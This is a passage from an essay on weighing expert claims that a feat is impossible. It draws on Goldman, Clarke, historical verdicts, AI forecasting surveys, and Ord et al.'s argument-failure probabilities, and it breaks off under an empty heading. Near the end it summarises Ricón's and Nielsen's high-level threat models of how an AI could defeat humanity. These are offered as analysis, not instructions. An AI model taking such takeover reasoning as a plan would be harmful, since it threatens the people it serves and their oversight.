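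The philosopher Alvin Goldman, in *Experts* (2001), asked whether a novice can have good reasons to trust one expert over another without becoming an expert. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice might use: the arguments each expert gives, agreement from other experts, third parties' appraisals of the two experts, the two experts' interests, and their track records. He thinks each kind can help but can also mislead.

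### Five kinds of evidence

A novice can seldom judge the arguments directly, because only an expert can check the premises that matter most. Goldman suggests watching how the debate goes instead. If the engineer who fears dust answers every point against her, while her opponent leaves her points unanswered, she probably knows more about the subject. This is weak evidence, since a practised debater or a well-coached witness can also answer quickly and smoothly. An expert can also win the argument about one route and still be wrong about the result. But an outsider who knows no physics can still notice some things, such as an expert retreating from "never" to "seldom", as Smalley did.

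Agreement among experts can be strong evidence if they reach their verdicts independently. Suppose each engineer has an 80 per cent chance of calling the voyage feasible if it is, and a 20 per cent chance if it isn't. One engineer's "yes" then multiplies the odds that it is feasible by 0.8/0.2 = 4, which raises the probability from 50 to 80 per cent. A second independent "yes" raises the odds to 16 to 1, or 94 per cent, and five would raise them to 1,024 to 1.

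Now suppose the other four believe whatever the first one believes. They would have said "yes" whether or not the voyage was feasible, so each of their answers multiplies the odds by 1, and the probability stays at 80 per cent. Goldman compares them to a guru's followers. He also shows that someone who repeats the first engineer's opinion only 40 per cent of the time adds nothing either, if that figure is the same whether the opinion is true or false.

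Most real cases fall somewhere in between. If a colleague who has read the first engineer's report would endorse it 90 per cent of the time when it is right and 60 per cent of the time when it is wrong, her endorsement multiplies the odds by 1.5 and brings the probability to 86 per cent. So we should ask how experts came to agree before we count how many do. Their agreement is stronger evidence if they ran separate experiments, or if one looked hard for mistakes in the other's work, than if they learnt the answer from the same textbook.

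Appraisals by third parties, including degrees and professional titles, have the same weakness. Goldman points out that people award credentials partly because the candidate has mastered what they themselves believe. If the whole field is mistaken, its credentials go to people who have learned its mistakes. He cites the psychologist Robyn Dawes, who argued in 1994 that much of the expertise of mental health professionals was scientifically doubtful despite their many qualifications.

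Experts' interests are often the easiest thing for an outsider to discover. Goldman reports a study of published research on new cancer drugs, which found unfavourable conclusions in 38 per cent of the studies funded by non-profit organisations but only 5 per cent of those funded by drug companies. Part of this difference may arise because companies choose to fund studies of drugs they already find promising. Interests can also bias a whole field. Researchers who compete for grants may all exaggerate the evidence for their approach, which leaves an outsider with no unbiased rival to compare them with. In disputes over powerful AI, companies gain from high expectations and some of their critics gain from alarm, so interests often give an outsider no reason to favour either side.

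Goldman thinks track records may be the best evidence of expertise. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether there would be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but on that day anyone there will be able to see whether there is one. People can therefore check an expert's past answers without knowing how the expert reached them. This works best when a question has a huge number of possible answers, because the expert is then unlikely to have been right by luck. Experts with good records can also vouch for others who have none, such as the people they trained.

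Verdicts about distant feats are poorly suited to this test. Nobody can score a claim about a fifty-year voyage for at least fifty years, and events can refute "no agent could ever do it" but never conclusively confirm it. Critics of the whole approach add that using these criteria well takes expertise, since judging whether two engineers formed their opinions independently, for instance, requires knowing a good deal about how engineers work. This is a good reason not to expect much precision. But laypeople can still apply some of the criteria, as when a juror without a chemistry degree notices that the only witness for a drug works for its maker.

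### Whose expertise counts

The five criteria help us find the better expert on a subject, but first we have to choose the right subject. An engineer who has spent thirty years building rockets knows what today's rockets can do and what tends to go wrong with them. But whether *any* engine could get a craft to Proxima Centauri in fifty years is partly a question about energy and momentum, and a physicist who has never built anything may be better at answering that part. The same physicist may have no idea how long it takes to develop and test an engine.

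The three questions about a claim therefore require different expertise. Physicists and chemists know most about whether the result is possible. People who have built similar things know more about whether someone could reach it from a given starting position by a given date. The last question, whether the agent would find a way, requires knowledge of what much more capable agents can discover, and nobody has much experience of that.

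Knowledge of a field's present methods can even mislead experts. Chess masters underestimated Leela at rook odds because their experience came from games against humans and ordinary engines. The experts who thought it hopeless to forecast weather from past data were judging by the method they knew.

We shouldn't conclude that outsiders know better. The masters were right that no program would win with a king and eight pawns, and experts often remember failures that outsiders have never heard of. When a specialist says that something can't be done, it's useful to ask whether an outsider with unlimited intelligence would run into the same obstacle. If the obstacle is conservation of energy, it limits every agent. But a specialist who answers "we've tried everything we can think of" is mostly describing the field's own abilities.

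### Two ways of being wrong about the impossible

The best-known attempt to learn from experts' mistaken verdicts is by the science-fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke, who distinguishes two kinds of mistake in *Profiles of the Future* (1962). In a *failure of nerve*, the expert has all the relevant facts but doesn't accept what they imply. In a *failure of imagination*, the expert reasons well from the known facts, but a vital fact is still undiscovered and the expert doesn't allow for that.

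Clarke's main example of a failure of nerve is flight. In December 1896, the physicist Lord Kelvin declined to join the Aeronautical Society, writing to one of its members that he had "not the smallest molecule of faith" in aerial navigation other than ballooning. He gave no argument in that letter. Seven months earlier, Samuel Langley's unmanned steam-powered aeroplane had flown about a kilometre.

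In an article published on 22 October 1903, the astronomer Simon Newcomb gave a reason to doubt that a flying machine could carry a person. Doubling every dimension of a machine makes it eight times as heavy but gives its wings only four times the area, so each square metre of wing has to carry twice the weight. A design that works for a small machine may therefore fail for one big enough to carry a person. Two years earlier, he had written that such a machine would need "some new metal or some new force".

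Newcomb's geometry is correct, but it doesn't prove his conclusion. Lift grows with the square of the speed, so the larger machine can carry twice the weight per square metre by flying √2, or about 1.4, times as fast. Its builders also don't have to enlarge every part in proportion. The Wright brothers flew eight weeks after the article appeared, with a petrol engine and a frame of wood, cloth and wire. Newcomb did have some evidence for his view, since Langley's full-sized machine had crashed into the Potomac earlier that October. But large birds and successful gliders should have made him doubt that a flying machine needed a new metal.

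Clarke lists Ernest Rutherford's verdict on atomic energy as a failure of imagination. In September 1933 The Times reported that Rutherford, the founder of nuclear physics, had said anyone who looked for a source of power in the transformation of atoms was "talking moonshine". His colleagues had split lithium nuclei by firing protons at them. Each successful hit released about 17 million electronvolts, far more than a proton carried, but nearly all the protons missed. If each proton carries 0.5 million electronvolts and one in a hundred million succeeds, the experimenter puts in 50 trillion electronvolts for every 17 million released, so the method is useless as a power source.

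Within weeks, the physicist Leo Szilard thought of a way round this. If a nucleus that absorbed one neutron released two, each of those could split another nucleus, and the reaction would continue without anyone firing more particles at it. After 80 doublings it would have reached about 10²⁴ nuclei, as many as in half a kilogram of uranium. Szilard didn't know of any element that behaved like this. In December 1938, chemists in Berlin discovered that uranium splits, and the first reactor ran in December 1942. Rutherford may also have been less sure than he sounded. The historian John Jenkin has argued that Rutherford privately told a senior British official to keep an eye on the subject.

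Kelvin's estimate of the age of the Earth doesn't fit neatly into either category. In 1862 he assumed that the Earth had begun as molten rock at about 3,900°C and had been cooling ever since, with heat reaching the surface only by conduction. The temperature in mines rises by a certain amount *G* for every metre of depth, and the longer the Earth has been cooling, the smaller *G* should be. On this model, the Earth's age is

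*t* = *T*² / (π*κG*²),

where *T* is the starting temperature and *κ* measures how fast heat spreads through rock. With Kelvin's figures of 0.036°C per metre for *G* and 37 square metres a year for *κ*, this gives about 98 million years. He allowed a range of 20 to 400 million, which seemed too short for evolution as Darwin described it. The true age is about 4.5 billion.

Kelvin underestimated the Earth's age mainly because he assumed that heat moves through the deep Earth only by conduction, when hot rock also slowly rises and carries heat with it. People usually blame a failure of imagination instead, because he didn't account for radioactivity, which heats the Earth from inside and wasn't discovered until 1896. But in 2007 the geophysicists Philip England, Peter Molnar and Frank Richter showed that adding radioactive heat to Kelvin's model barely changes the answer. Kelvin's former assistant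 John Perry, who was an expert on the right subject, had pointed out in 1895, while Kelvin was still alive, that the Earth could be billions of years old if heat moved more easily through its interior. But Kelvin had far more prestige.

Early verdicts on machine chess are harder to score, because some of the famous ones were not predictions of how well machines would play. Mortimer Taube, a pioneer of computerised library catalogues, wrote in 1960 that machines "cannot play chess any more than they can play football". He meant that part of playing chess is seeing and enjoying the relations between the pieces, which he thought no machine could do. He wasn't denying that a machine could choose good moves. The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus, in a 1965 report called *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, mocked the chess programs of the day and observed that none could play even amateur chess. Two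 years later he lost to a program called Mac Hack. People have cited the loss ever since as refuting a prediction, although his remark described the programs that existed when he wrote. Kasparov did make a prediction in 1989, that no machine would ever beat him, and it was wrong.

### Verdicts that held and promises that slipped

In 1775 the Academy of Sciences in Paris announced that it would no longer examine designs for perpetual-motion machines or attempts to trisect the angle with straightedge and compass. Both verdicts have held for two and a half centuries, though inventors kept trying to prove the Academy wrong. The academicians had weaker grounds than we have now. They relied on what they knew of mechanics and on long experience of failed designs. Wantzel did not prove trisection impossible until 1837, and physicists did not state the general law of conservation of energy until the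 1840s.

Faster-than-light signalling has had at least one serious test. In September 2011 a team in Italy reported that neutrinos sent from CERN, 730 kilometres away, seemed to arrive about 60 nanoseconds earlier than light would have. The team had checked its work for months and had found no error. Most physicists still expected one, because many other experiments agreed with relativity. In 2012 the team traced most of the discrepancy to a badly connected optical cable.

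Experts have also been confidently wrong in the other direction. Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, two founders of AI research, predicted in 1958 that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997, 29 years after that deadline. In 1955 the physicist Homi Bhabha told an international conference in Geneva that people would learn to release fusion energy in a controlled way within two decades. Fusion powers the Sun, so it is physically possible, but the Sun confines its fuel by its own weight, which a reactor on Earth can't do. No power station runs on fusion yet. In December 2022 an American laboratory got more energy out of a fusion target (3.15 megajoules) than its lasers had delivered to it (2.05), but the lasers had drawn about 300 megajoules from the grid.

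| Kind of reason | Verdict | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Well-tested law | No signal can travel faster than light | Has held |
| Mechanics and long experience of failure | No perpetual-motion machine can work (Academy, 1775) | Has held; later physics explained why |
| Calculation from a doubtful model | The Earth is at most 400 million years old (Kelvin, 1862) | Wrong by a factor of more than ten |
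| Scaling up one kind of design | Carrying a person through the air needs a new metal or force (Newcomb, 1901) | Wrong within about two years |
| Inefficiency of the known method | Power from atoms is moonshine (Rutherford, 1933) | True of the known method, false in general |
| A demanding definition | Machines cannot play chess (Taube, 1960) | Winning games doesn't test it |
| Confidence in one's own judgement | No faith in aeroplanes (Kelvin, 1896); no machine will beat me (Kasparov, 1989) | Both wrong |
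| Existence proof, with no worked-out method | Controlled fusion energy within twenty years (Bhabha, 1955) | Decades late |
| Early progress | A computer chess champion within ten years (Simon and Newell, 1958) | 29 years late |

The verdicts that appealed to a general principle did better than those that appealed to present methods. The distinction between limits on the result and limits on a method gives us a reason to expect this beyond these few cases. Clarke's distinction is less helpful for judging a new verdict, because nobody can list the vital facts that are undiscovered. A failure of nerve is easier to spot in advance, because we can ask whether something the verdict would lead us not to expect already exists, perhaps on a small scale, as Langley's model did in Kelvin's case.

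### Why such lists give no base rate

Five of the seven negative verdicts in the table that events could test turned out wrong, at least as general claims. This fraction is not a reliable estimate of how often experts are wrong when they call something impossible, because writers collect famous errors for being surprising and funny. They rarely record the times an engineer looked at an inventor's drawing and correctly said it wouldn't work.

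Imagine that experts declare 1,000 things impossible and are right about 950 of them. Half of the 50 mistaken verdicts become famous, but only one in fifty of the correct ones does. People then remember 25 mistaken verdicts and 19 correct ones. Someone who judged experts only by these 44 verdicts would think they were wrong 57 per cent of the time, when the true figure is 5 per cent.

We can't simply correct for this, because we don't know how much more likely errors are to become famous than correct verdicts. Timing adds another bias, because a "never" can be publicly refuted on a particular date but has no date on which it is confirmed. And some wrong verdicts may never come to light, since people who believe a feat is impossible don't attempt it.

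Clarke based a well-known rule on his collection of examples. He wrote that when a distinguished but elderly scientist says something is possible, the scientist is almost certainly right, and when the scientist says it is impossible, very probably wrong. Bhabha's prediction only partly fits the first half of the rule, since he was at least right that controlled fusion was possible, but wrong that people could exploit it by 1975. The second half would have led us to expect perpetual motion to work, because distinguished scientists said it was impossible. Clarke's examples do show that even very eminent experts can be badly wrong, since a few well-documented cases are enough to establish that.

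### Wrong but justified

Yudkowsky has asked whether scientists' pessimism about a technology was ever justified by the evidence of their day but turned out to be wrong. If there are no such cases, then whenever scientists were mistakenly pessimistic, a careful person could have detected the fault at the time.

Kelvin's verdict on flight was clearly not justified, and neither was Newcomb's request for a new metal. Rutherford is a better candidate for a justified verdict. In 1933 he had good evidence that firing protons at nuclei wastes energy, and nobody knew of a reaction that would sustain itself. He had less reason to draw a conclusion about the transformation of atoms in general, because James Chadwick had discovered the neutron in Rutherford's own laboratory the year before. The neutron has no electric charge, so a nucleus doesn't repel it.

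Kelvin was more careful about the Sun than he was about aeroplanes. In 1862 he argued that it couldn't keep shining for many millions of years more, "unless sources now unknown to us are prepared in the great storehouse of creation". He had stated exactly what would make him wrong, and the Sun did have such a source, nuclear fusion.

This suggests that the question is partly about wording. If we trim each verdict to what the evidence supported, such as "proton beams won't give us power", the justified verdicts are true. The only errors are then in extending the verdicts to other methods, which looks unjustified. A fairer test would use probabilities. If someone is right to give each of several technologies a 5 per cent chance, about one in twenty should succeed, and the pessimism about that one was still justified. According to the physicist Isidor Rabi, Enrico Fermi put the chance of a chain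 reaction in uranium at about 10 per cent in 1939. That may have been reasonable before measurements showed that fission released enough neutrons to sustain one, and Fermi went on to build the first reactor.

So some pessimistic predictions that turned out wrong were probably justified, but we should expect the justified ones to include a probability, like Fermi's 10 per cent, or a condition, like Kelvin's "unless". An unqualified "never" is much harder to defend when no law supports it.

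### How well experts have forecast AI

To avoid the bias in lists of famous errors, we need to choose the questions first and then count all the answers. Researchers have come closer to doing this for AI than for most technologies.

*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) was an early attempt to assess expert predictions about AI. It used a database of 257 predictions going back to the 1950s, 95 of which gave a date for a machine with roughly human abilities. The experts disagreed widely, and as a group their dates looked no different from those of non-experts or from predictions that had already failed. Experts and non-experts both most often expected AI to arrive 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. The data didn't support the popular joke that people predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths.

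Armstrong and Sotala concluded that nobody seemed to be an expert on when AI would arrive. Their evidence was good for that period, but it came from predictions that people had chosen to publish. Many of the predicted dates were also still in the future, so even predictions that resemble past failures may still come true.

Later surveys sent the same questions to many researchers. Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues report in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that 2,778 researchers in 2023 gave a 50 per cent chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047, thirteen years earlier than in the 2022 survey. In the next round, taken in December 2024 and published in September 2026, the date moved to 2042, according to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report. But the researchers' estimate for when machines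 could take over every *occupation* was 2098. Occupations consist of tasks, so the 56-year gap is hard to make sense of, and the researchers who ran the survey say they don't know why it is so large. An outsider who saw only one of the two questions would get a very different idea of what experts believe from one who saw only the other.

Only about one in ten of the researchers invited in 2024 replied, and Portfolio adds that people at the leading AI companies were probably under-represented because those companies now publish less. This may matter because they know about systems that outsiders haven't seen. They also stand to gain the most from impressive forecasts.

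Forecasts with short deadlines are easier to score. A 2022 tournament brought together 169 domain experts and superforecasters, and the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* examines the 38 tournament questions that have since been settled. AI systems reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025. The domain experts had given this a probability of 8.6 per cent, and the superforecasters 2.3 per cent. Across this and three other AI benchmarks, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of about 25 per cent, and the superforecasters about 10 per cent.

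The same people were too optimistic about green technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the median forecast was $4.50 among superforecasters and $3.50 among experts. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed about 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the experts had expected 0.60 million. This is evidence against always adjusting expert forecasts in the same direction, for example by assuming that experts underrate new technology.

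The Forecasting Research Institute's more recent surveys show the same underestimation of AI. In late 2025 it asked a panel how well the best AI model would do in 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming. The institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reports a median expert forecast of 14 per cent, rising to 33 per cent by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 per cent.

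This apparent leap of five years' progress in a few weeks needs careful interpretation because the benchmark's problems change over time, and GPT-5.2 was tested on those from the third quarter of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that scores on later sets may be lower, although the forecasting question will still settle at 33 per cent or more. A reader of its post added that the set had only 15 hard problems, of which GPT-5.2 solved five. Four earlier models had solved one each, covering three different problems in total. A score of five out of 15 is compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 12 to 62 per cent, so the experts' forecast of 14 per cent may have been closer to the models' actual ability than to the headline score.

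Scores on LiveCodeBench Pro also depend on which problems people count. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, says that AI reached 53 per cent on the benchmark by the end of 2025. In its makers' first published results, the best model without outside tools had solved 53 per cent of the medium problems and none of the hard ones, so Todd's figure may not be comparable with the institute's.

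Another forecast became outdated just as quickly. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panellists predicted the longest software task, in hours of human work, that any AI would complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts and 3.5 among superforecasters. On 8 May, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model. Nearly all of the gain that panellists expected over about eight months had therefore arrived before the survey closed.

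Some forecasters did better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports that the median forecast in another survey was almost exactly right on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems (40 per cent, against an actual 40.7). The median forecast for Cybench, a test of hacking skills, was 62 per cent, well below the 82 per cent that AI systems scored. The median did not badly overestimate progress on any of the benchmarks the paper describes.

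Todd compared several groups' forecasts over the 18 months to October 2026 and found that the leaders of AI companies had come closest, erring only slightly on the optimistic side. This is a problem for anyone who judges forecasters only by their interests, since few people gain more from optimistic forecasts. But when progress is fast, the most optimistic forecasters will look most accurate whatever their reasons, so we can't tell from one such period whether they are skilled or just hopeful by temperament. Simon and Newell had the same kind of confidence in 1958, and it led them to be wrong by three decades.

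Most of these questions were also about what developers would achieve in a year or two, while disputes about powerful agents usually concern much more distant feats. The Forecasting Research Institute found correlations close to zero between how well participants in the 2022 tournament did on the short-term questions and how worried they were about catastrophic risks by 2100. Even if one of the two engineers had a much better record of predicting next year's rocket launches, we would still have little idea whom to believe about dust at a twelfth of the speed of light.

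## Putting a probability on the claim

Suppose a foundation has to decide whether to fund the fifty-year voyage to Proxima Centauri. Its trustees can't settle the engineers' dispute about dust, but they still need some idea of how likely the mission is to succeed. Before they heard from either engineer, they gave it a 30 per cent chance. The engineer who fears dust then sends them a long calculation that gives the craft only a 1 per cent chance of arriving. They shouldn't simply replace 30 with 1, because the calculation may be wrong. (These figures are illustrative, as are all the other probabilities for the voyage. Nobody has measured any of them.)

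### An analysis that may be wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, show how to allow for this. A calculated probability holds only if the argument behind it is sound. If X is the event and A means that the argument is sound, then

P(X) = P(X given A) × P(A) + P(X given not A) × P(not A).

The trustees think the engineer's analysis is 80 per cent likely to be sound. If it isn't, they are back where they started, at 30 per cent. The voyage's chance is therefore

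0.01 × 0.80 + 0.30 × 0.20 = 0.008 + 0.060 = 6.8 per cent.

Nearly nine-tenths of this probability comes from *argument failure*, the possibility that the analysis is mistaken. If the engineer refined her estimate from 1 per cent to one in a million, the overall probability would drop only to 6.0 per cent. If she instead convinced the trustees that her analysis was 95 per cent likely to be sound, it would drop to about 2.5 per cent.

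Falling back on the prior is a simplification. Ord and colleagues consider P(X given not A) the hardest number to estimate, and the prior can be higher than its true value. If an engineer overestimated the dust by a factor of two, the calculation is wrong, but the hull may still wear away. The 80 per cent should also reflect the prior. Someone with strong independent reasons to expect success should be more suspicious of a calculation that predicts failure, just as physicists were suspicious of the result that seemed to show neutrinos travelling faster than light.

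The formula matters most for very small probabilities, and it was developed for catastrophes. Suppose a report puts the chance of a disaster at one in a billion. If the report's argument has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being flawed, and a flawed argument would leave a one-in-a-thousand chance of disaster, the total is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

One of their real cases is a safety analysis for an American particle collider. Physicists had estimated the chance that it would produce a form of matter able to consume the Earth at less than two in a billion per year. The physicists' argument took about thirty steps. Even if each step had only a one-in-ten-thousand chance of error, the argument would have a 0.3 per cent chance of containing an error, over a million times their estimate. After the collider had run for five years, Max Tegmark and Nick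 Bostrom found a flaw. The physicists had treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, without allowing for the fact that nobody would be here to observe it if the Earth had been destroyed. Correcting this gave an even lower risk, below one in a trillion per year. The conclusion held even though the argument for it was flawed, which is why the fallback probability needs as much thought as the chance of a flaw.

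*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability below 10⁻⁴⁰ for a later collider. No human argument is reliable enough to support such a number on its own. Programmers, for example, write bugs that ruin a calculation far more often than once in a billion times, according to *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument*.

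This reasoning doesn't make everything look possible, as some people worry it would, and the four-year voyage still looks very unlikely. If an argument against a claim fails, we only go back to the probability we would give the claim without that argument, and for some claims that is also close to zero. Even if physicists were slightly wrong about relativity, it wouldn't follow that anyone could send a craft faster than light.

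### Theory, model and calculation

To estimate the chance that an analysis is sound, Ord and colleagues divide it into three parts:

P(A) = P(theory adequate) × P(model adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation correct).

The theory is the set of general laws the engineer relies on, such as the laws of collision. The model is her simplified picture of this case, including how many grains lie along the route and what they do to a hull. The calculation is the arithmetic and the computer code.

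People make calculation errors even when lives depend on the answer. Hospital studies suggest that staff get the dose wrong for 1 to 2 per cent of the drugs they give. Model errors can be much larger. In 1954 American weapons designers expected a nuclear test called Castle Bravo to yield 4 to 8 megatons, but it yielded 15 because they had left out the contribution of one form of lithium. They understood the physics well and had strong reasons to be careful. Ord and colleagues class Kelvin's estimate of the Earth's age as a theory failure because it left out radioactivity, but it was mainly a model failure because he ignored the movement of rock inside the Earth.

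The trustees might put the three parts at 0.99, 0.83 and 0.97, which multiply to about 0.80. Having separate figures helps them decide what to check. If a second engineer repeats the arithmetic and the last figure rises to 0.999, the voyage's chance falls only from 6.8 to 6.2 per cent. If an experiment with real dust and hull material confirms the model and the middle figure rises to 0.97, the voyage's chance falls to 3.0 per cent.

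An 80 per cent chance of soundness can be reasonable even for careful work. An argument with thirty necessary steps, each 99 per cent reliable and independent of the others, is sound only 74 per cent of the time. Retractions give a lower limit for serious error, because most flawed papers are never retracted. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between one in a thousand and one in a hundred biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal received as much scrutiny as the best ones.

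A second analysis helps if it could fail only for reasons that don't affect the first. Suppose another team reaches the same 1 per cent by an independent method that is also 80 per cent likely to be sound. The chance that both analyses are unsound is then only 4 per cent, and the voyage's chance falls to 2.2 per cent. If both teams took their dust figures from the same faulty survey, the second analysis adds almost nothing.

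The correction applies equally to good news. The engineer who trusts the shield sends the trustees an analysis that gives the voyage a 95 per cent chance. If they had only this analysis and thought it 60 per cent likely to be sound, their answer would be

0.95 × 0.60 + 0.30 × 0.40 = 69 per cent.

Optimistic analyses also often cover only part of the claim. The shield calculation may show that a craft already travelling at full speed would survive, but somebody still has to build an engine and launch the craft in time. If the chance of that is 40 per cent, a sound shield analysis supports a probability of only 0.95 × 0.40 = 38 per cent for the voyage, and the corrected figure is 35 per cent.

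Once the trustees have both analyses, they can't keep rating one 80 per cent likely to be sound and the other 60, because the two contradict each other and at most one is sound. They might settle on 60 per cent for the pessimist, 25 for the optimist and 15 for neither. If they take the optimist's 95 per cent as covering the whole mission, their new probability is 29 per cent, almost exactly their prior.

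### Where the prior comes from

The trustees could base their prior on how often similar projects have succeeded, but that rate depends on which projects they count as similar. Most space missions that reach the launch pad succeed, while none of the many proposals for interstellar probes has led to a launch. Lists of experts' famous errors don't supply a base rate either. The prior is therefore best given as a range. With the pessimistic analysis alone, a prior between 10 and 50 per cent gives a final probability between 2.8 and 10.8 per cent.

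The Kasparov argument is easy to count twice. Suppose the trustees would give ordinary engineers a 10 per cent chance and think a superintelligence would multiply the odds by four, which gives about 31 per cent. If somebody then reminds them that clever agents usually find a way, and they multiply the odds by four again, they reach 64 per cent without having learnt anything new.

Double counting can also occur in the fallback term, P(X given not A). A trustee may say that a superintelligence would surely succeed if the dust analysis is wrong, and set this term at 90 per cent, which raises the answer from 6.8 to 18.8 per cent. But even if the analysis is wrong about dust, the superintelligence would still need an engine. Pessimists can make the same error if they start with a low prior because they have heard about the dust, then lower it again when they read the analysis.

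To avoid this, we can give the agent's skill a place of its own, using the three questions about whether a feat is possible, reachable and found:

P(success) = P(possible) × P(reachable, if possible) × P(found, if reachable).

Multiplying 0.95, 0.40 and 0.50 gives the voyage a 19 per cent chance of success. An agent that almost always finds a way when one exists would raise the last factor to 0.99 and the chance of success to just under 38 per cent.

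Ability can also raise the middle factor. If an agent spends twenty years on design and construction, it has thirty left for the flight, so the craft must average 14 per cent of the speed of light. If the agent finishes in five years, the craft need average only 9.3 per cent. This gain is limited, because even a craft launched on the first day would have to average 8.4 per cent.

We also shouldn't assume that the last factor is close to 1 for any superintelligence. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, imagines asking an all-knowing oracle whether there is a cheap and easy way to destroy the world. The answer depends on physics and existing technology. Whether a superintelligence could discover the method is a separate question, and he thinks it might not be able to, because the gap between current human knowledge and complete knowledge is so large.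 He suspects that such methods exist and that a superintelligence would find them. He can't prove either, but separating the two questions lets a reader disagree with him about only one.

### Ten routes to one result

Defenders of a feat often say that there are many ways to do it. Suppose designers propose ten engines for the voyage, each with a 5 per cent chance of working. If the engines succeed or fail independently, the chance that at least one works is

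1 − 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 40 per cent.

If all ten engines depend on one shared fact, such as whether any hull survives the dust, the chance that at least one works is still only 5 per cent. The expected number of working engines is 0.5 in both cases, but with a shared cause either all ten work or none do.

Most real cases lie between these. Suppose every engine needs a heat-resistant material that has a 10 per cent chance of being possible, and each engine has an even chance of working if the material is possible. Each engine's chance is still 5 per cent, and the chance that at least one of the ten works is about 10 per cent. Designing a thousand more engines wouldn't raise that chance above 10 per cent, because they all need the material.

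Critics often refute one scenario and treat the matter as settled. If the ten engines are independent, refuting one lowers the probability that at least one works only from 40 to 37 per cent. In the example with the shared material, the same refutation lowers it from 10 to about 5 per cent, because the failure of one engine is also a reason to doubt that the material is possible. A critic who shows that no such material can exist has refuted all ten engines.

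Defenders often answer a refutation with another scenario. After five of the ten independent engines have failed, the chance that at least one of the rest works is still 23 per cent. If the engines all depend on the shared material, the chance is about 0.3 per cent. The defender therefore needs to explain how the new scenario avoids whatever made the old one fail. Later scenarios may also be weaker because people usually offer their best idea first.

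### The use of a concrete case

Even if refuting one scenario may settle little, there is a good reason to write one. José Luis Ricón gives it in *Set Sail For Fail?*, an essay on his blog Nintil about whether an AI could defeat humanity. He found that writers often asserted that it could without giving much detail, or relied on advanced nanotechnology, rapid self-improvement or superhuman persuasion. He couldn't tell whether physical limits ruled those out, so he assumed none of them would happen and asked what options were left.

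His answer is speed, memory and planning. He imagines Google's staff sharing thoughts directly, remembering everything they want to and thinking a hundred times as fast as now, and judges that such an organisation could threaten human survival "if allowed enough time". The example is stronger because it leaves out doubtful premises, each of which would make the argument less likely to hold. If an argument needs three independent premises, each with an even chance of being true, the chance that all three are true is 12.5 per cent. But "enough time" sets no deadline, and he doesn't say how soon people would notice or what they would do.

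Ricón also objects to the idea that a superintelligence will always find some way nobody has thought of. He argues that we know the laws of physics fairly well, unlike someone from the tenth century who couldn't have imagined an air conditioner. He makes an exception for software. Attackers once took over phones by building a working computer inside the code that reads an old image format, which hardly anyone would have listed as a danger. He expects more surprises of this kind wherever an agent can simulate a system accurately, and far fewer in politics, where it can't. This is a reasonable guide to how much probability to reserve for unlisted routes, although nobody has tested it.

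Nielsen explains why it is hard to give a convincing scenario of catastrophe. A detailed and correct account of how to destroy the world would be dangerous, so responsible people don't publish one. A convincing warning would also lead people to act, making the catastrophe less likely. And any path to catastrophe that a human can describe in detail doesn't require superhuman intelligence.

The first two reasons apply only to harmful feats. Nobody has to keep a cure or a starship engine secret for the public's safety, so the lack of a plan for one is stronger evidence that it is infeasible, just as a failed search is stronger evidence when it would probably have found whatever was there.

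Nielsen's third reason applies to every feat, but defenders still need to give some detail. A person may be able to describe a route that only a faster or more skilful agent could complete before the deadline. That description would still show which steps are in doubt.

### A century of biology in a decade

Amodei's forecast for biology is a harder and more useful case than the starship, because it concerns real laboratories and patients. In 2024 he predicted that powerful AI would let people make the next 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years. Fifty years in ten would be a fivefold speed-up, and a hundred in five would be twentyfold. His central guess is about tenfold. The fivefold version is the easiest to defend, and with the details fixed it might read:

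> Millions of copies of a model smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields go to work on biology. They start with the laboratories that exist that day and can direct people and robots. Regulators cooperate but still require proof. Within ten years, medicine has advanced as far as it would have in fifty years without AI, and trials have shown that the new treatments work.

The forecast period starts when such a model exists. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that this could be as little as one to two years away or considerably further, so by his account the period hadn't started yet. Results from 2025 and 2026 can therefore test his reasoning about what slows biology down, but they can't yet show whether the forecast is right. A reader of *How AI could slow scientific progress* similarly complained that the essay answered predictions about very different future systems with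 evidence about the models of July 2025.

The result is also hard to measure, since nobody will see the fifty years without AI. Amodei lists specific outcomes he expects, including preventing or treating nearly all natural infectious diseases, preventing Alzheimer's, and perhaps reducing cancer deaths and new cases by 95 per cent or more. These outcomes would take more progress than the headline claim describes. He says cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 per cent a year. At that pace, they would fall by 64 per cent in fifty years and 87 per cent in a hundred, and a 95 per cent reduction would take almost 150. He also expects human lifespan to double, but admits in a footnote that it might not be possible to confirm this within the ten years.

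The ordinary pace may be slowing, which would make the headline easier to achieve. OpenAI notes that the cost of developing drugs roughly doubles every nine years. If that continued for fifty years, a new drug would cost about 47 times as much to develop as it does today, and the next fifty years without AI might bring fewer new treatments than the last fifty.

### What intelligence adds in a laboratory

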